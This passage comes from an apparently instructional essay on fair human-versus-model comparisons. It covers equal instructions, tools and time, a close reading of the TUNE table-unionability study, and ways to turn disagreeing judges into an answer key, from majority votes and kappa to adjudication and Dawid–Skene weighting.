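Clear definitions can make agreement much higher. For one of the 14 tasks, the researchers rewrote the rules to say explicitly what to include and exclude, and Krippendorff's alpha among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, although two small, older ones did worse with the longer instructions. In the supplier study, one sentence defining "company" would make the Calloway pair answerable.

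People and model also need the same view of the data. An analyst may see 12 of 30 columns and have to scroll for the rest, while the model receives all 30 as plain text. A spreadsheet may drop leading zeros from a registration number that the model receives in full. Sometimes the model has less information, as in StatQA, which gave models column summaries instead of whole tables. For pictures, Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in when details matter, or stating that the display limited the human score. The equivalent for tables is to let people scroll, sort and widen columns, and to check that people and model receive the same characters.

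The analysts and the model should also have equivalent tools. If the model can run code or search the public company register, the analysts should have a spreadsheet and the register too. If only the analysts can look up a missing number, they may be able to answer a pair like Dunmore Joinery that is ambiguous for the model.

The number of answer options also affects scores. Kang and colleagues gave people 192 picture questions with two options each, and then the same questions with the original two to five options. With the original options, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, depending on the viewing conditions, and model accuracy fell by 18 to 26. A model's score with two options is therefore not directly comparable to a person's score with five.

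It is best to offer a "cannot tell" option to both the people and the model. If only the people have it, they will look worse, because a model that must always answer "yes" or "no" gains points by guessing. Suppose an analyst knows the answer to 26 of the 40 pairs, is wrong about 8 and has no idea about 6. If the analyst chooses "cannot tell" for those 6 and earns no points for them, the score is 65%. If the analyst has to guess, the average score rises to 72.5%. It is also best to explain beforehand that "cannot tell" is right for unanswerable pairs and wrong for answerable ones. On ambiguous pairs, the researcher could accept it if the person or model names the missing information.

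Time is harder to equalise, because a model may take seconds and doesn't get tired. Kang and colleagues found that people were 8.8 points more accurate when they could look at a picture without a time limit than when they saw it for 80 milliseconds, yet only one of the 101 test reports they examined stated a time limit. A limit of 30 seconds per pair could also make accountants less accurate when they read tables. A sensible rule is to let the people and the model finish and to record how long they took. If the firm's staff normally get two minutes per pair, two minutes is a reasonable limit for a study of whether the model could replace them.

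Long sessions also make people careless. The political-science researchers limited each crowd worker to 20 texts for this reason, and the median worker took about 13 minutes for the whole survey. Forty pairs of records could easily take an hour or more, so the analysts should have a break. Each analyst should see the pairs in a different random order, so the same pairs don't always come last.

The model isn't paid, but pay influences how hard people try. A fixed fee per pair rewards speed. An hourly wage is closer to how an accounts assistant is paid at work, but it gives no extra reason to be careful. A bonus for right answers encourages care, but on an ambiguous pair it rewards people for guessing what the researcher had in mind. An hourly wage with a bonus on only the answerable pairs would probably work well, as long as the analysts don't know which pairs those are.

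The analysts must not use AI unless the study is about people who do. Suppose two of five analysts who would each have scored 65% copy the answers of the model under test, which scores 80%. The human mean rises to 71%, and the accuracy gap shrinks from 15 points to 9. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disabled copying and pasting and added a hidden text field that only automated programs would fill in, along with other checks for bots. These measures probably deter casual cheating, but they can't stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone. Blocking copy and paste would also hinder an analyst who wants to look up a registration number. With only five analysts, it is simpler to have them work in a room with the researcher.

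## How non-specialists did on ambiguous tables: one study in detail

Klimenkova and colleagues asked 58 students whether it made sense to stack two tables into one by adding the rows of the second below those of the first. Stacking this year's customer list on last year's makes sense, but stacking a customer list on a list of warehouses does not. Database researchers call tables that fit together this way "unionable". In 2026, Klimenkova and colleagues released the students' 464 judgements as a dataset called TUNE, along with how long each judgement took and how confident the student was. Marimuthu, Klimenkova and Shraga (2025) had presented the first results from the same survey at a workshop, in *Humans, Machine Learning, and Language Models in Union*.

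The tables come from UGEN, a collection generated by a language model to test programs that search for unionable tables. The researchers chose 13 pairs and prepared each with and without column headings, making 26 in total. From these they built 32 questions, half with "yes" as the correct answer and half with "no", using some pairs twice and leaving a few out. They split the questions into four sets of eight. Each student answered one set, so each question got between 13 and 16 judgements. All 32 questions come from at most 13 pairs of tables, so they are less varied than 32 questions about separate pairs would be.

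Half of the students were studying for a master's degree, 31% for a PhD and 19% for a bachelor's. About 81% were majoring in data science or computer science, and all of them knew how databases organise tables. For each question, students first answered "yes" or "no", then rated their confidence on a slider from 0 to 100 that started at 50. They could also explain their answer, and did so 83% of the time. A question took 85 seconds on average, so a set of eight took about 11 minutes.

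### The pair that split 8 to 7

The survey paired a table listing continents, countries and languages with one listing continents, cities and languages. Of the 15 students who judged this pair, eight said the tables were unionable and seven said they were not. Their average confidence was 73%.

The "yes" voters looked at what the columns mean. One voter, 92% confident, pointed out that two of the three columns hold the same kind of thing in both tables, while the third holds countries in one and cities in the other. The "no" voters applied stricter rules. One was 95% confident that a union requires the same number of columns, matching column names and compatible data types. Another, 94% confident, objected that one table is about the languages of countries and the other about the languages of cities.

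The first objection is partly wrong. In SQL, the language that most databases use, the columns in a union must match in number, order and type, but their names can differ. The second objection is better, because the stacked table could have France in one row and Lyon in the next, and counting its rows would then give the wrong number of countries. But someone who wanted to know which languages people speak on each continent could still use the table, so the pair is ambiguous, much like Calloway Freight and its subsidiary.

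Specialists disagree about the definition too. *Understanding Human Judgment in Table Unionability* (Marimuthu, Klimenkova and Shraga, 2026), a set of conference slides, lists four definitions from database research. The traditional one requires all columns to correspond, and a relaxed one requires only some. The other two also require only some, but those columns must be meaningful or consistent with their context. Countries and cities meet the relaxed definition but not the traditional one.

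The answer key has "yes" for what appears to be the same pair in the workshop study. The majority was therefore right by a single vote. If one student in the majority had chosen differently, the majority's score on the whole test would have been three points lower.

Marimuthu and colleagues also describe two students who gave opposite answers to this pair. The first answered "yes" in 28 seconds with 91% confidence, explaining that both tables have five rows and three columns, all containing text. By that reasoning, any two text tables of the same size would be unionable, even if their subjects were unrelated. The second student took 103 seconds, changed the answer once and settled on "no" with 70% confidence, because the column names differed and one table had extra information. Only the first student got the point, so scores based on "yes" or "no" alone don't show whether a student understood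 the tables or just counted the columns.

### The scores as counts

Since half the answers were "yes", someone guessing at random would get about 50% right. The students did somewhat better individually and much better as a group. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Question set | Students | Correct judgements | Questions the majority got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 90 of 128 (70.3%) | 8 of 8 |
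| 2 | 13 | 60 of 104 (57.7%) | 4 of 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 69 of 120 (57.5%) | 7 of 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 66 of 112 (58.9%) | 5 of 8 |
| All | 58 | 285 of 464 (61.4%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |

Klimenkova and colleagues report 61.2% for single students and 75.2% for the majority vote. The small differences probably arise because they averaged rounded percentages for the four sets.

The majority's score ranges from 50% to 100%, although the researchers tried to make the sets equally difficult. Each set has only eight questions, so each question is worth 12.5 points and a few close votes can change the score a lot. Individual students did almost equally well on sets 2 and 3, but the majority got four questions right on set 2 and seven on set 3. Voting helps only when the mistakes are spread out. If six of 15 students are wrong on every question, the majority is still right every time, but if nearly everyone is wrong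 on the same few questions, the majority is wrong on those too. The students who answered set 2 may therefore have shared a misunderstanding, or the answer key may have been wrong or used a different definition from theirs. The individual votes would help to distinguish ambiguous cases from other problems, since a 7–6 vote against the key suggests an ambiguous case, while a 12–1 vote suggests a misleading question or a bad key.

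Small groups of judgements can also produce strange patterns. Marimuthu and colleagues compared accuracy by the number of times a student clicked before submitting an answer. Students were right on 5 of 15 judgements after four clicks and on 15 of 16 after five, a difference that the extra click is unlikely to explain.

The researchers then repeated the survey with 60 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies. The new participants came from many more occupations, and only 16 worked or had trained in computing. They were right on 67.3% of 480 judgements, and the majority answer was right on 26 of the 32 questions (81.3%). They were also faster, at 65 seconds per question.

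This is the opposite of what happened on FinQA, where online workers did far worse than finance professionals. One possible reason is language, since 82% of the online participants were native English speakers, while some of the students had only intermediate English. Another is that database courses teach strict rules for unions, which would hurt students' scores when the answer key uses a looser definition. There is little evidence for either explanation, and some of the difference may be luck. The improvement in the majority votes, from 75% to 81%, amounts to two questions.

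The repeat does support the claim that voting helps on these questions. In both groups, the majority vote scored about 14 points higher than the average person. But both groups answered the same 32 questions, so the repeat is evidence that the result holds for other people, but it doesn't test whether the result holds for other tables.

### Models alone and models with human answers

The abstract of the TUNE paper describes language models as useful "second opinions". To judge a second opinion, a reader needs to know how the model would answer without hearing the first. The two papers report such a score for only one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In the workshop study, it saw only the tables and got 19 of 32 questions right (59.4%). The paper concludes that individual humans performed better. At 61%, the average student would have got 19.6 questions right, about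 half a question more than the model.

Marimuthu and colleagues then added the students' answers to the prompt, for instance that 9 out of 13 people had said "yes", along with their average confidence and decision time. Llama's score rose to 24, the same as the students' majority. Copying the majority's answers would also have given 24, but the scores on the separate sets suggest that Llama did more than copy, since it did worse than the majority on set 1 and better on sets 2 and 4. It may have combined the votes with its own reading of the tables.

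For the TUNE paper, Klimenkova and colleagues tested eight open models on the questions and chose Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B for its accuracy and the quality of its confidence ratings. When its prompt included a single student's judgement, along with that student's confidence, decision time and clicks, Qwen was right 73.1% of the time, 12 points better than the students. The paper doesn't report Qwen's accuracy without human answers in the prompt, so it's unclear whether the students' answers helped or hurt.

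The table puts these results beside those of Starmie, a program built to search for unionable tables, and the best method in the paper.

| Who or what answered | Used the students' answers? | Right out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 19 |
| Average student | | 19.6 |
| Qwen-3-32B with the votes and search programs' scores | Yes | 21 |
| Starmie | No | 23 |
| Students' majority | | 24 |
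| Llama 3.3 70B with the votes | Yes | 24 |
| Qwen-3-32B with the votes | Yes | 24 |
| Online participants' majority | | 26 |
| Best trained classifier, with the votes and search programs' scores | Yes | 27 |

Both language models are well behind current ones, so their scores don't show how a model would do today. Starmie's result is more surprising. Without any input from respondents, it got 23 answers right, compared with the majority's 24.

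The paper's headline result is the best method's 84.4%, or 27 questions. That method was a nearest-neighbour classifier, not a language model. This simple program finds the most similar questions among those it has already seen and gives their most common answer. It judged similarity using statistics about the students' votes and behaviour, and the scores of Starmie and two other search programs. The researchers trained it on three sets of questions and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this until every set had been the test.

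It beat the students' majority by three questions, and there are reasons to doubt even that lead. The researchers tried four kinds of classifier with many combinations of inputs and reported the combination that did best on these 32 questions, so some of its success is probably luck. The same tables recur across the sets, sometimes without their headings, so a program that looks for similar questions may find the same pair of tables in its training data, with the answer attached. A fairer test would keep every version of a pair in the same set. Anyone using the method would still have to put each question to about 15 people, although a plain vote of the online participants did almost as well.

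### Confidence

The students' average confidence was between 71% and 80% on each set of questions, well above their accuracy of 61%. Klimenkova and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence and measure it in two ways.

The first is calibration, which they define as average confidence minus accuracy. A positive number means that people are overconfident, and a negative number means that they are underconfident. The second is resolution, which measures whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. To calculate it, a researcher pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer had higher confidence (*C*) and how often it had lower confidence (*D*), leaving out ties. Resolution is (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*). It is 1 if every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, 0 if right answers had higher confidence as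 often as lower, and −1 if every right answer had lower confidence than every wrong one.

Suppose an accounts assistant judges four pairs of supplier records. Two answers are right, with confidence of 90% and 60%, and two are wrong, with confidence of 80% and 50%. Average confidence is 70% and accuracy is 50%, so calibration is +20 points. Of the four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has higher confidence in three (90 against 80, 90 against 50, and 60 against 50) and lower confidence in one (60 against 80), so resolution is (3 − 1) / 4, or 0.5. The assistant is overconfident, but a firm could still use these confidence ratings by having someone recheck the least confident answers first.

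TUNE reports both measures separately for "yes" and "no" answers in each set. Calibration was positive in all eight groups, from 11 to 24 points. Resolution varied from −0.28 to 0.48, but none of the eight values was statistically significant, so the differences between sets may be noise. In the repeat, calibration ranged from −2 to 14 points, and only one resolution value, 0.35, was significant. The evidence that people were overconfident on average is fairly consistent, but there is little evidence that they were less confident in their wrong answers.

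Ambiguity could produce much of this overconfidence. On the pair that split 8 to 7, only eight of the 15 students (53%) could match the key. The students' average confidence was 73%, so calibration is +20 points. A student who was sure that countries and cities don't belong in one column may have been right about that and wrong only about which definition the key followed. The formula treats that mistake the same as misreading the tables.

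Average calibration can also hide overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out. Someone who is 100% confident on half the questions and 20% confident on the other half, but gets 60% right on each half, has a perfect calibration score of zero.

Earlier studies also found overconfidence in a related task, matching the columns of two databases. For example, "poCode" in one database and "orderNumber" in the other might both hold purchase order numbers. *Learning to Characterize Matching Experts* (Shraga, Amir and Gal, 2020) tested 140 undergraduates who had taken database courses. On average, 55% of the matches a student proposed were right, and the student found 33% of the true matches. A student's confidence differed from the share of their proposed matches that were right by an average of 33 percentage points, counting gaps in either direction.

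In the same study, underconfident students did better than students overall: 84% of them got more than half of their proposed matches right, compared with 53% of all students. At least some of this difference comes from how calibration is calculated, which is confidence minus performance. A student with very good results will usually count as underconfident even with ordinary confidence, and a student with poor results rarely will. The difference is therefore not a good reason to choose less confident people for the task.

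*PoWareMatch* (Shraga and Gal, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which people became more willing over time to accept matches they had little confidence in. This is another reason to give each analyst the cases in a different order.

Whether people appear overconfident can depend on how researchers interpret the rating scale. In *LOUC*, Solomon, Shraga and their co-workers (2023) had 147 students and online workers each judge 30 pairs of columns on a scale from 0 (certainly not a match) to 100 (certainly a match), with 50 as neutral. They converted each rating into confidence by doubling its distance from 50, so a rating of 75 became 50%. By this measure, participants were underconfident on average. If the same conversion were right for TUNE, the average rating of about 75 would become about 50%, and the students would look underconfident by 11 points.

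It probably isn't right for TUNE, because those students had already answered "yes" or "no" and were rating how certain they were. But the slider started at 50, and some students may have taken 50 to mean "no idea" while others took 0 to mean that. A researcher can avoid this problem by asking, "What is the chance that your answer is correct?" On a yes-or-no question, someone with no idea should then answer 50%.

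Solomon and Shraga's participants also leaned towards "yes". They called 63% of the pairs matches, though only half were. This tendency raises accuracy on true matches and lowers it on the other pairs. It might explain why, in the questionnaire at the end of the TUNE survey, students were right about 89% of the time on clearly unionable examples and 62% on ones that were not. Klimenkova and colleagues suggest that recognising a valid union may be easier than ruling one out.

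### One definition in the key, several in the students' heads

The biggest weakness of TUNE as a human baseline is that the students may not have known what counted as correct. Under UGEN's definition, two tables are unionable if some of their columns correspond in meaning, and the "yes" pairs in the survey shared between one and four columns. The researchers instead told the students that the judgement involves several factors and that interpretations may vary, then scored every answer against UGEN's definition. This was reasonable for learning how people think about unionability, a main purpose of the study. It is much less suitable for measuring how well people can do the task, since one sentence stating UGEN's rule would have settled the question about countries and cities.

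Some of the key's answers may be wrong even by its own definition. In *Something's Fishy In The Data Lake*, Boutaleb, Amann and colleagues (2025) examined two versions of UGEN and found both unionable pairs marked as not unionable and the reverse. For example, two archaeology tables are marked as not unionable although they have the same columns in a different order. Another pair is marked as unionable although one table describes historical cultures and the other has columns such as "Technology" and "Education". They also had one of Google's Gemini models judge the pairs. Gemini answered "yes" where the key has "no" for 33.8% of pairs in the first version and 23.6% in the second. They checked a sample of 20 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with most of them.

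These figures don't mean that a third of TUNE's answers are wrong. Klimenkova and colleagues picked only 13 pairs, perhaps avoiding the worst, and they don't report which version of UGEN they used. On the other hand, they showed the students cut-down versions of the tables, half of them without headings. Two tables may obviously correspond when a reader can see ten named columns, but not when the reader can see only three unnamed ones.

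The "experts" in the TUNE paper were non-specialist analysts with a good background, although some had worked on combining data before. Nobody tested professionals who combine tables for a living, so the 61% accuracy does not apply to them. To estimate the best that people can do, Klimenkova and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the ten highest-scoring students in each set, and individual accuracy rose to between 64% and 80%. But they chose the ten by their results on the same eight questions, which rewards lucky guesses as well as skill, and set 2 had only 13 students to choose from.

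TUNE has an advantage over most answer keys because it includes every vote. Klimenkova and colleagues propose, as future work, using the share of "yes" votes as each pair's score. The pair of countries and cities would then get 0.53, and a program that called them unionable would no longer count as entirely right.

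## Turning disagreement into an answer key

The supplier study has 40 pairs of records but no answer key. Suppose three judges assess every pair without consulting one another. They are separate from the analysts, the five accounts assistants who take the test. All three judges agree on 26 pairs and split two to one on the other 14.

The researcher has several ways to deal with the 14 pairs. The majority can decide, the judges can talk until they agree, or a specialist can rule on each pair. A statistical model can give the more reliable judges more weight. The researcher can also drop the pairs or keep the votes themselves as the answer.

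### Majority vote

A vote needs no work beyond the original 120 judgements. Judgements can be cheap when cases are short. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid $4,078 for five judgements on each of 10,500 texts and images, or less than 8 cents per judgement. Comparing two company records carefully would cost more.

A majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if the judges are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of three judges is right 70% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, because any one of the three could be wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

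If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352, so the vote does worse than one judge. Judges in a single study may be right 70% of the time overall but only 40% of the time on hard pairs like Tarn Valves and Orrin Flow Systems, whose names differ. The vote then improves the key on easy pairs and makes it worse on hard ones.

Mathematicians call results of this kind jury theorems, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) review in *Jury Theorems*. In the oldest, by Condorcet, the chance that a majority of competent, independent jurors is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, find the independence assumption unrealistic because it requires that only the truth link the jurors' votes. Jurors in a courtroom all hear the same evidence, and if it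 is misleading, it misleads all of them.

The judges of supplier records also share evidence, because they see the same two records and read the same instructions. Suppose a fifth of the pairs mislead every judge, and each judge is right on 87.5% of the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.875), but extra judges now help much less.

| Each judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
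|---|---|---|---|
| Right 40% of the time, independent errors | 35.2% | 31.7% | 15% |
| Right 70% of the time, independent errors | 78.4% | 83.7% | 98% |
| Right 70% of the time, a fifth of pairs mislead everyone | 76.6% | 78.7% | 80% |

The shared misreadings lowered the vote's accuracy by less than two points with three judges and by 18 points with 25, and accuracy would not exceed 80% with any number of judges. Adding judges corrects careless slips, but not mistakes that the records or instructions lead many of them to make. Unanimous answers can also be wrong for this reason, so the researcher should have someone check a few of the 26 pairs on which the judges agreed.

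### The accounting-standards dataset

Akasukpe and colleagues combined several of these methods in their dataset on the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a set of accounting rules. Each of its 20,000 cases pairs one rule with one passage from a company's financial statements, and the possible answers are "complied", "not complied" and "not applicable".

Three language models first answered every case. They agreed on 11,161 cases, and their shared answer became the label. The other 8,839 went to three junior IFRS analysts, who could not see the models' answers or one another's. Two senior specialists designed the procedure and handled the difficult cases. To save work, the analysts mostly labelled separate cases, and only 163 went to more than one analyst.

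| Cases | Who labelled them | Judges per case |
|---|---|---|
| 11,161 | Language models that all agreed | Three models, no people |
| 8,676 | A junior analyst | One |
| 2 | Junior analysts | Two |
| 161 | Junior analysts | Three |

The analysts were unanimous on 81 of the 161 cases, split two to one on 75, and gave three different answers on 5. Each of the two-to-one cases was given the majority's answer. The senior specialists jointly reviewed all 80 split cases, along with 21 that the analysts had flagged as difficult. They agreed on an answer for three of the five cases without a majority. The other two were still unresolved when labelling ended, so Akasukpe and colleagues left them out of the published dataset.

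They report that pairs of analysts agreed 65.8% of the time, which follows from the case counts. Three analysts make three pairs, so the 161 cases give 483 comparisons. The 81 unanimous cases add three agreements each, the 75 two-to-one splits add one each, and the three-way splits add none. The total is 81 × 3 + 75 = 318 agreements out of 483, or 65.8%.

Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. If everyone answered "not applicable" most of the time without reading anything, they would often agree. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this with the formula (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*). To find chance agreement, the researcher takes each answer's share of all judgements, squares it and adds up the squares. If the three answers made up 60%, 20% and 20% of the judgements, chance agreement would be 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44.

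Akasukpe and colleagues report a kappa of 0.39, which implies chance agreement of about 44%. The analysts' actual agreement was about 22 percentage points higher, which is 39% of the 56-point gap between chance and perfect agreement.

A kappa of 0.39 is low, but the 163 cases given to more than one analyst were unusually difficult. The models had disagreed on all of them, and they included all 44 cases on which the three models had given three different answers. Those 44 made up 27% of the 163 cases but only 0.5% of the full 8,839. The analysts would probably have agreed more often on the rest of the 8,839.

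The 161 cases also give a rough idea of how far to trust a label from one analyst. In the 156 cases with a majority, 75 of the analysts' 468 answers (16%) were in the minority. If the 8,676 single-analyst cases were equally difficult, about 1,400 of their labels would differ from a three-person vote. The real number is probably smaller, but estimating the difference would require a second analyst to label a random sample of those cases. No person checked the 11,161 labels from the models.

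### What kappa leaves out

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue that a high kappa is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good answer key. It isn't sufficient because two judges who make the same mistake still agree. Even if their mistakes are independent, two judges who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions will agree on the wrong answer for 4% of them.

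Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the judges, so a high value isn't necessary. Suppose two judges of supplier records are each right 95% of the time, on duplicates and non-duplicates alike, and their errors are independent. They agree on 90.5% of pairs. If half of the pairs are duplicates, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81. If only a tenth are duplicates, most answers are "no", so chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to 0.61, even though the judges are just as accurate. A report should therefore give the raw counts next to kappa, as Akasukpe and colleagues do, so that readers can see how it was calculated.

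### Discussion and adjudication

Discussion is a good way to correct oversights. The judges first answer alone, and the researcher records their answers. The judges then meet to go through the 14 split pairs. Each judge points to the field or definition behind their answer and may change the answer. A judge who overlooked the matching number for Tarn and Orrin will probably change their answer at once. At five minutes a pair, the meeting would take 70 minutes, or three and a half hours of paid time for the three judges.

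During discussion, people may give way to whoever is most senior or most confident. Their first answers need to stay on file, because agreement after an hour's discussion is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who answered separately. Discussion also doesn't always end in agreement, as the two accounting specialists found.

Judges can instead settle many of the questions before they start. Ke and colleagues had all ten of their annotators label about 50 cases from each task as a trial. They collected the annotators' questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the instructions. Five annotators then labelled each case independently. This keeps the final judgements separate, and the answers help with every later case. For the supplier ledger, a trial would bring up the meaning of "company" before anyone had judged a scored pair.

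In adjudication, another person or panel decides the cases on which the first judges disagreed. This is quick, since the supplier study needed only 14 rulings, and it makes good use of an expensive specialist. But one person's opinion then settles all the most doubtful cases. It is best if the adjudicator answers before looking at the judges' answers.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used adjudication in a side study of India's rules on rooftop solar panels. Each case was an invented application with an electricity bill, an installer's proposal and a utility record. The judge had to decide whether to approve the application, which stage it failed at if rejected, and which clauses of the regulations determined the outcome. An AI-assisted process had already produced an answer key. Two of the authors, neither a legal professional, checked it without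 seeing its answers.

They had planned to discuss their disagreements but dropped the meeting to save time. Instead, the third author decided every disputed case from the documents and the two sets of answers, also without seeing the key. But this author had led the work that produced the key and may have read the regulations the same way, so an outsider would have been a better check.

The two checkers had 20 cases in common, and how much they agreed depended on the question.

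| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What is the decision? | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0.60 |
| At which stage does the application fail? | 17 of 20 (85%) | 0.79 |
| Exactly which clauses decide it? | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.14 |

Some of the disagreement over clauses was only about notation. One person might write "4.2" and the other "4(2)". In other cases, several sets of clauses supported the same outcome, so two people could agree that an application fails but give different valid reasons.

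Whether these checkers count as 80% or 15% reliable depends on the question. If a supplier study asks only whether two records name the same company, a figure like the 80% is the relevant one. If it also asks which fields prove it, one judge may name the registration number and another the number and the address. The researcher should then standardise the notation and accept any set of fields sufficient to settle the answer, because requiring an exact match would count a difference in thoroughness as an error.

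### Weighting the judges

A majority vote gives careful and careless judges equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposes a way to estimate how often each judge is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. The method was developed for medical histories that several doctors had taken from the same patients. It gives each judge an error table, which records how often the judge gives each possible answer when a particular answer is true.

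The calculation usually starts from the majority vote and then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the answers. For each case, use the error tables, and how common each answer is, to calculate the probability of each possible answer.
2. Update the judges. Use those probabilities to recalculate the error tables and how common each answer is.

It stops when the numbers barely change from one round to the next.

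Passonneau and Carpenter give an example of the first step in which the majority loses. In terms of supplier records, suppose that 20% of the pairs are duplicates and that the judges have these error tables:

| Judge | Says "yes" to a duplicate | Says "yes" to a non-duplicate | Answer on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Yes |
| B | 65% | 30% | Yes |
| C | 90% | 20% | No |

If the pair is a duplicate, A and B are right and C has missed it. The probability that a pair is a duplicate and gets these three answers is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. If the pair is not a duplicate, A and B have raised a false alarm and C is right. The probability of that combination is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The chance that the pair is a duplicate is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three judges said "yes".

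The main reasons are that C rarely misses a duplicate and that A and B often mark non-duplicates as duplicates. Even if half of all pairs were duplicates, the chance of "yes" would be only 34%. In the second step, this pair counts as 0.11 of a duplicate and 0.89 of a non-duplicate in every judge's table, which slightly raises the estimated false-alarm rates of A and B.

Weighting takes almost no computing time, but it needs many judgements. Passonneau and Carpenter used it to label the meanings of words in sentences, with about a thousand sentences per word and up to 25 online workers per sentence. The supplier study has 40 pairs. If only four are duplicates, the estimate of how often each judge recognises a duplicate depends on four cases, and the model must also estimate which four they are. A plain vote followed by adjudication is a better choice at that size.

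The Dawid–Skene model can also fail with thousands of cases if there are too few judges. Akasukpe and colleagues applied it to the three language models' answers to the 8,837 disputed cases with a human label. Its answers matched the human label 64.1% of the time, the same rate as a majority vote of the three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone matched it 73.7% of the time.

The vote did worse than its best member because GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" on 95.5% of these cases, while people gave that answer on only 15.8%. Whenever either of the other models also said "not complied", that answer won. A weighting method that should correct for such a judge didn't do so because, as Akasukpe and colleagues explain, three judges give too little information to fill in a full error table for each. A simpler method that estimates one reliability score per judge reached 74.8%.

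A set of trusted answers can give the model better starting estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify programmers' comments about AI and set the initial error tables from 400 human labels. With only two judges, there would otherwise have been little basis for choosing between their answers when they disagreed.

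Like voting, the Dawid–Skene model assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. If A and B both overlook registration numbers, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the model may estimate a high error rate for C, who reads the numbers. The model also assumes that there is a true answer. If A and B take "company" to mean the legal entity and C takes it to mean the whole group, the model will assign C a high error rate for using a different definition.

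### Dropping cases and splitting the results

The simplest remedy is to drop the unresolved cases, and its effect depends on how many there are. Akasukpe and colleagues dropped 2 of 20,000 cases, which can hardly have mattered. Shah and colleagues dropped 18 of their 60 cases because the adjudicated outcome differed from the key. On another 36, the outcome matched and only the clauses differed. They had planned to drop those too, which would have left 6 cases. After seeing the disagreements, but before testing any model, they changed the rule and kept 42.

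The new rule was reasonable, since Shah and colleagues' test didn't depend on the full set of clauses. Still, the same judgements could have produced a test of 6 or 42 cases, so the researcher should decide what counts as unresolved before looking at them. Even with the looser rule, the key failed other quality checks, and Shah and colleagues draw no conclusions from its scores.

Dropping disputed pairs, like dropping ambiguous ones, means the score no longer describes the firm's whole list. The researcher can instead keep them and report results by how strongly the judges agreed. Suppose 24 of the model's 32 correct answers are on the 26 unanimous pairs and the other 8 are on the 14 split pairs. Its accuracy is then 92% on the unanimous pairs and 57% on the split ones. The 92% is more trustworthy, because the 57% may reflect the model's mistakes, errors in the answer key, or both.

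In *CAUSALVERIFY*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) used this kind of split to check an answer key produced by language models. Part of their test is to identify the statistical method an economics paper uses to establish cause and effect. Four models voted on the answer for 259 papers. One person then labelled 30 of them from the original papers, without seeing the votes. The models' votes were tied or scattered on five of the 30, which left 25 with a consensus answer.

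| Models' vote | Papers | Person gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| All four agreed | 4 | 4 |
| Three agreed | 5 | 5 |
| Two agreed, and the other two did not agree with each other | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 25 | 18 (72%) |

The person matched all nine answers that had at least three votes, but only 56% of those that had two. The sample is small, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck. If the number of votes made no difference, all seven mismatches would fall in the two-vote group only about 2% of the time.

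The total of 72% would be misleading by itself because the sample deliberately included many papers with a weak consensus. These made up 70% of the 30 papers, counting the five without an answer, but only 45% of all 259. The split is therefore more useful than the total. But it can't show who was wrong on the seven papers, because only one person checked them, and that person could also have shared the models' mistakes on the other 18.

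This key was also better for some questions than for others. The person and the models' consensus agreed on whether the effect was positive or negative for only 10 of 21 papers. In 9 of the 11 mismatches, the models' answer was "unclear".

### One right answer or several

Researchers disagree about whether an ambiguous case should have a single right answer. Passonneau and Carpenter favour one answer with a probability attached. They found that trained annotators agreed poorly on the meanings of some words. Once many online workers had labelled the sentences, however, the Dawid–Skene model could identify the meaning with high certainty in most of them. Poor agreement can therefore come from a few unreliable annotators or too few labels rather than from ambiguity.

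That is good evidence about hard cases but weaker evidence about ambiguous ones. The model's probabilities depend on the assumption that exactly one answer is true, so they can't show whether it is correct. A 95% probability that Calloway Freight and its subsidiary are different companies would mostly reflect how many judges took "company" to mean a legal entity.

A more modest case for one answer is that a test can choose a definition. In the part of their test that uses invented data, Zhang and colleagues score models against one reference calculation for each task, without claiming that it is the only correct analysis. This is fair only if the test gives the definition to both the people and the model. Using one definition also suits a firm that has to either merge two records or leave them separate.

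Ke and colleagues keep all five judgements for each case in their collection. They argue that even detailed instructions can be open to interpretation, so disagreement may reflect several valid readings, which a single label hides. Klimenkova and colleagues also want to preserve disagreement, and propose scoring each pair of tables by its share of "yes" votes.

But Ke and colleagues had first revised the instructions to remove the ambiguity they could find. They interpret the remaining disagreement as genuine difficulty, and a difficult case may well have one right answer. After these revisions, kappa ranged from 0.39, for a yes-or-no question about medical privacy, to 0.84, for sorting bills into 31 types. The low kappa could mean that privacy is open to interpretation, that people often made mistakes, or that one answer was much more common than the other.

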